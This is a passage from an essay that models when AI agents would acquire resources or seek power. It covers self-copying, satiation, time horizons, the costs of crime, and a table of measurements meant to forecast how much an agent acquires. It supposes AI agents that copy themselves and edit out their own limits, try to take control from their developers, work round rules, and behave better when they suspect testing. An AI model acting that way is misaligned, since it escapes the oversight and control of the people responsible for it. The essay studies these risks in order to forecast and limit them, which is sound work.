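Suppose an agent can run copies of itself that do nothing but acquire resources. The first copy brings in 100, each further copy brings in 5 less as the best opportunities run out, and each uses computing power worth 10. The agent would run 18 copies, since the nineteenth would only break even, and together they would bring in 855 after subtracting the computing power. The original would spend all its time on whatever it cares about. Agents with α at 0.1 and 0.6 would both do this, so the difference in their goals would no longer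 affect how much they acquire.

If copies need supervision, goals matter again. Suppose that each copy brings in 90 after costs, no matter how many there are, but takes 1% of the original's time to supervise. An agent with α = 0.1 runs 10 copies and acquires 900, while one with α = 0.6 runs 60 and acquires 5,400. The second still acquires six times as much as the first. But even the first, which cares much less about resources, acquires 15 times as much as the second did without copies.

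Copying can also raise α. A human number theorist can't buy more hours of her own thought, but an AI number theorist could pay to run copies of itself. Suppose it wants to get as many years of mathematics done as possible, can earn 100 in a year, and pays 10 for a year of a copy's work. It would get one year of mathematics by spending the year proving theorems, but could buy ten by spending the year earning. An agent that cared only about mathematics would therefore behave like the fund manager at first, unless its copies would mostly repeat each other's work or it wanted to prove the theorems itself.

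A task with a fixed requirement has the opposite effect. If a task needs 30 units and any more would be useless, an agent with α = 0.6 stops at 30. It would otherwise have acquired 60 without copies or 5,400 with supervised copies. The limit therefore most reduces acquisition by agents that can acquire resources easily.

An agent with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources to make sure it has succeeded, as Bostrom's hypothetical maker of 32 paperclips does. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, thinks this is unlikely. He argues that becoming slightly more certain that a button will stay pressed isn't nearly worth using up a star's energy, and that people have an economic incentive to build AI systems that take this into account.

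Both arguments can be right, depending on what resources cost to acquire. Suppose that finishing a task is worth $1,000 to an agent. With 30 units of resources, it has a 10% chance of failing, and every additional 30 units cut that chance by 90%. The second 30 units are worth $90 to the agent, the third $9 and the fourth $0.90. If each 30 units cost $30, the agent stops at 60 units. If they cost $0.50, it stops at 120. The agent acquires only twice as much when the cost is sixty times lower, which supports Crawford. But if additional resources cost nothing, the agent never has a reason to stop.

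Some of those burdens may be easy to avoid. One reply to Crawford describes an agent that stops early because it dislikes effort. The agent could rent a server, copy itself and remove that dislike from the copy, which would then work tirelessly on the 32 paperclips.

A longer horizon also increases what an agent ends up with. When savings grew at 5% a year for 40 years, the agents with α at 0.1 and 0.6 finished with about 140 and 700. Over 100 years, the same savings would grow to about 2,600 and 13,000. By contrast, an AI agent that cares only about its current task may not have time to benefit from more resources. For example, if an agent spends half an hour setting up extra computers that then double its speed, it gains nothing when it has only an hour to work, but it can do 15 hours' worth of work in eight hours.

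### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

An agent with reasons to acquire something may still have stronger reasons not to. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that a forecaster has to compare the agent's best way of seizing power with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run.

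Suppose she values her present life at 50, a rich life on the run at 100 and getting caught at 0. She dislikes lying and stealing enough to subtract 20 from the value of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 30 to her, so she stays honest. She would need a better than 70% chance to change her mind. If she liked her job enough to value her present life at 80, even certain success would not tempt her.

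Carlsmith notes that societies limit crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Difficulty wouldn't deter an agent that was sure to succeed, and if that agent had many routes to power, it could choose one it saw nothing wrong with. For most agents, though, a forecast needs separate measurements of what they want and what they can get, such as the six suggested in the table.

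| What to measure | How to measure it | Evidence against a forecast of heavy acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Resource share | Let the agent divide a fixed time between its task and getting more computing power | It spends little time on getting computing power, even when this would clearly improve its results |
| Satiation | Offer it more resources after it has what the task needs | It declines them, even when they are free |
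| Cost of acquiring | Record the time and money that each extra unit takes, with and without copies | The cost stays high when it can use copies |
| Horizon | Offer investments that pay off after an hour, a day or a month | It ignores any that pay off after its task ends |
| Constraints it respects | Forbid it to use a resource, then make the resource more and more useful | It leaves the resource alone and doesn't look for a way round the rule |
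| Chance of success | Compare its predictions with its results | It rarely succeeds, and knows this |

The opposite results would count against a forecast of restraint. A single test in which an agent shows restraint wouldn't be enough to support one, because some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Researchers should repeat each measurement in settings that look like ordinary work, where the stakes are low and real people can't lose anything.

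Satiation may be the hardest of the six to measure. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out what an AI agent wants that is easy to provide, such as a high score, and provide it unless they catch the agent undermining their control. The essay compares this to hunger, since people who can get food honestly have less reason to steal it. In its example, an agent with a guaranteed reward won't gamble it if doing so carries more than a 1% chance of getting nothing. If such an agent were 90% confident that its developers would provide the promised reward, it would try to take control only if it thought its chance of success was above about 89%.

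When the essay's author tried to elicit preferences from Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having any of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused to choose. The model may have had no such preferences or thought it wasn't supposed to have them.

Satisfying the wants known to the developer could also give an agent's other wants more influence. If 90% of its unintended motivation were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious, satisfying the first part would leave the ambitious part to drive its behaviour, although the agent would still have a reward to lose. According to the essay, the method is unlikely to work on AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Forethought, a research organisation, instead proposes giving agents diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit of resources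 is worth less to them than the last. Such an agent could still maximise expected utility, but would be less willing to gamble what it had for a chance of much more.

Any of these measurements could become circular, as explanations of human careers can, unless the forecaster uses them to predict something new. Suppose an agent with no resources and an earning ability of 100 spends 20% of its time acquiring resources. The model implies that its α is 0.2, and that it should cut this time to 12% if given 10 units of resources and to zero if given 25. If the agent still spends 20%, either the forecaster has misunderstood its goal or the agent is acting from habit.

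The human evidence suggests that equally skilled models with very different training should acquire different amounts of resources when given the same freedom to do so, and that their earlier choices between resources and other aims should predict which acquire the most. Researchers could test both predictions. If the models all acquired about the same amount, or if remaining differences in skill predicted the amounts and the earlier choices didn't, it would be a mistake to expect goals to explain differences in resources among AI agents as they do among people.
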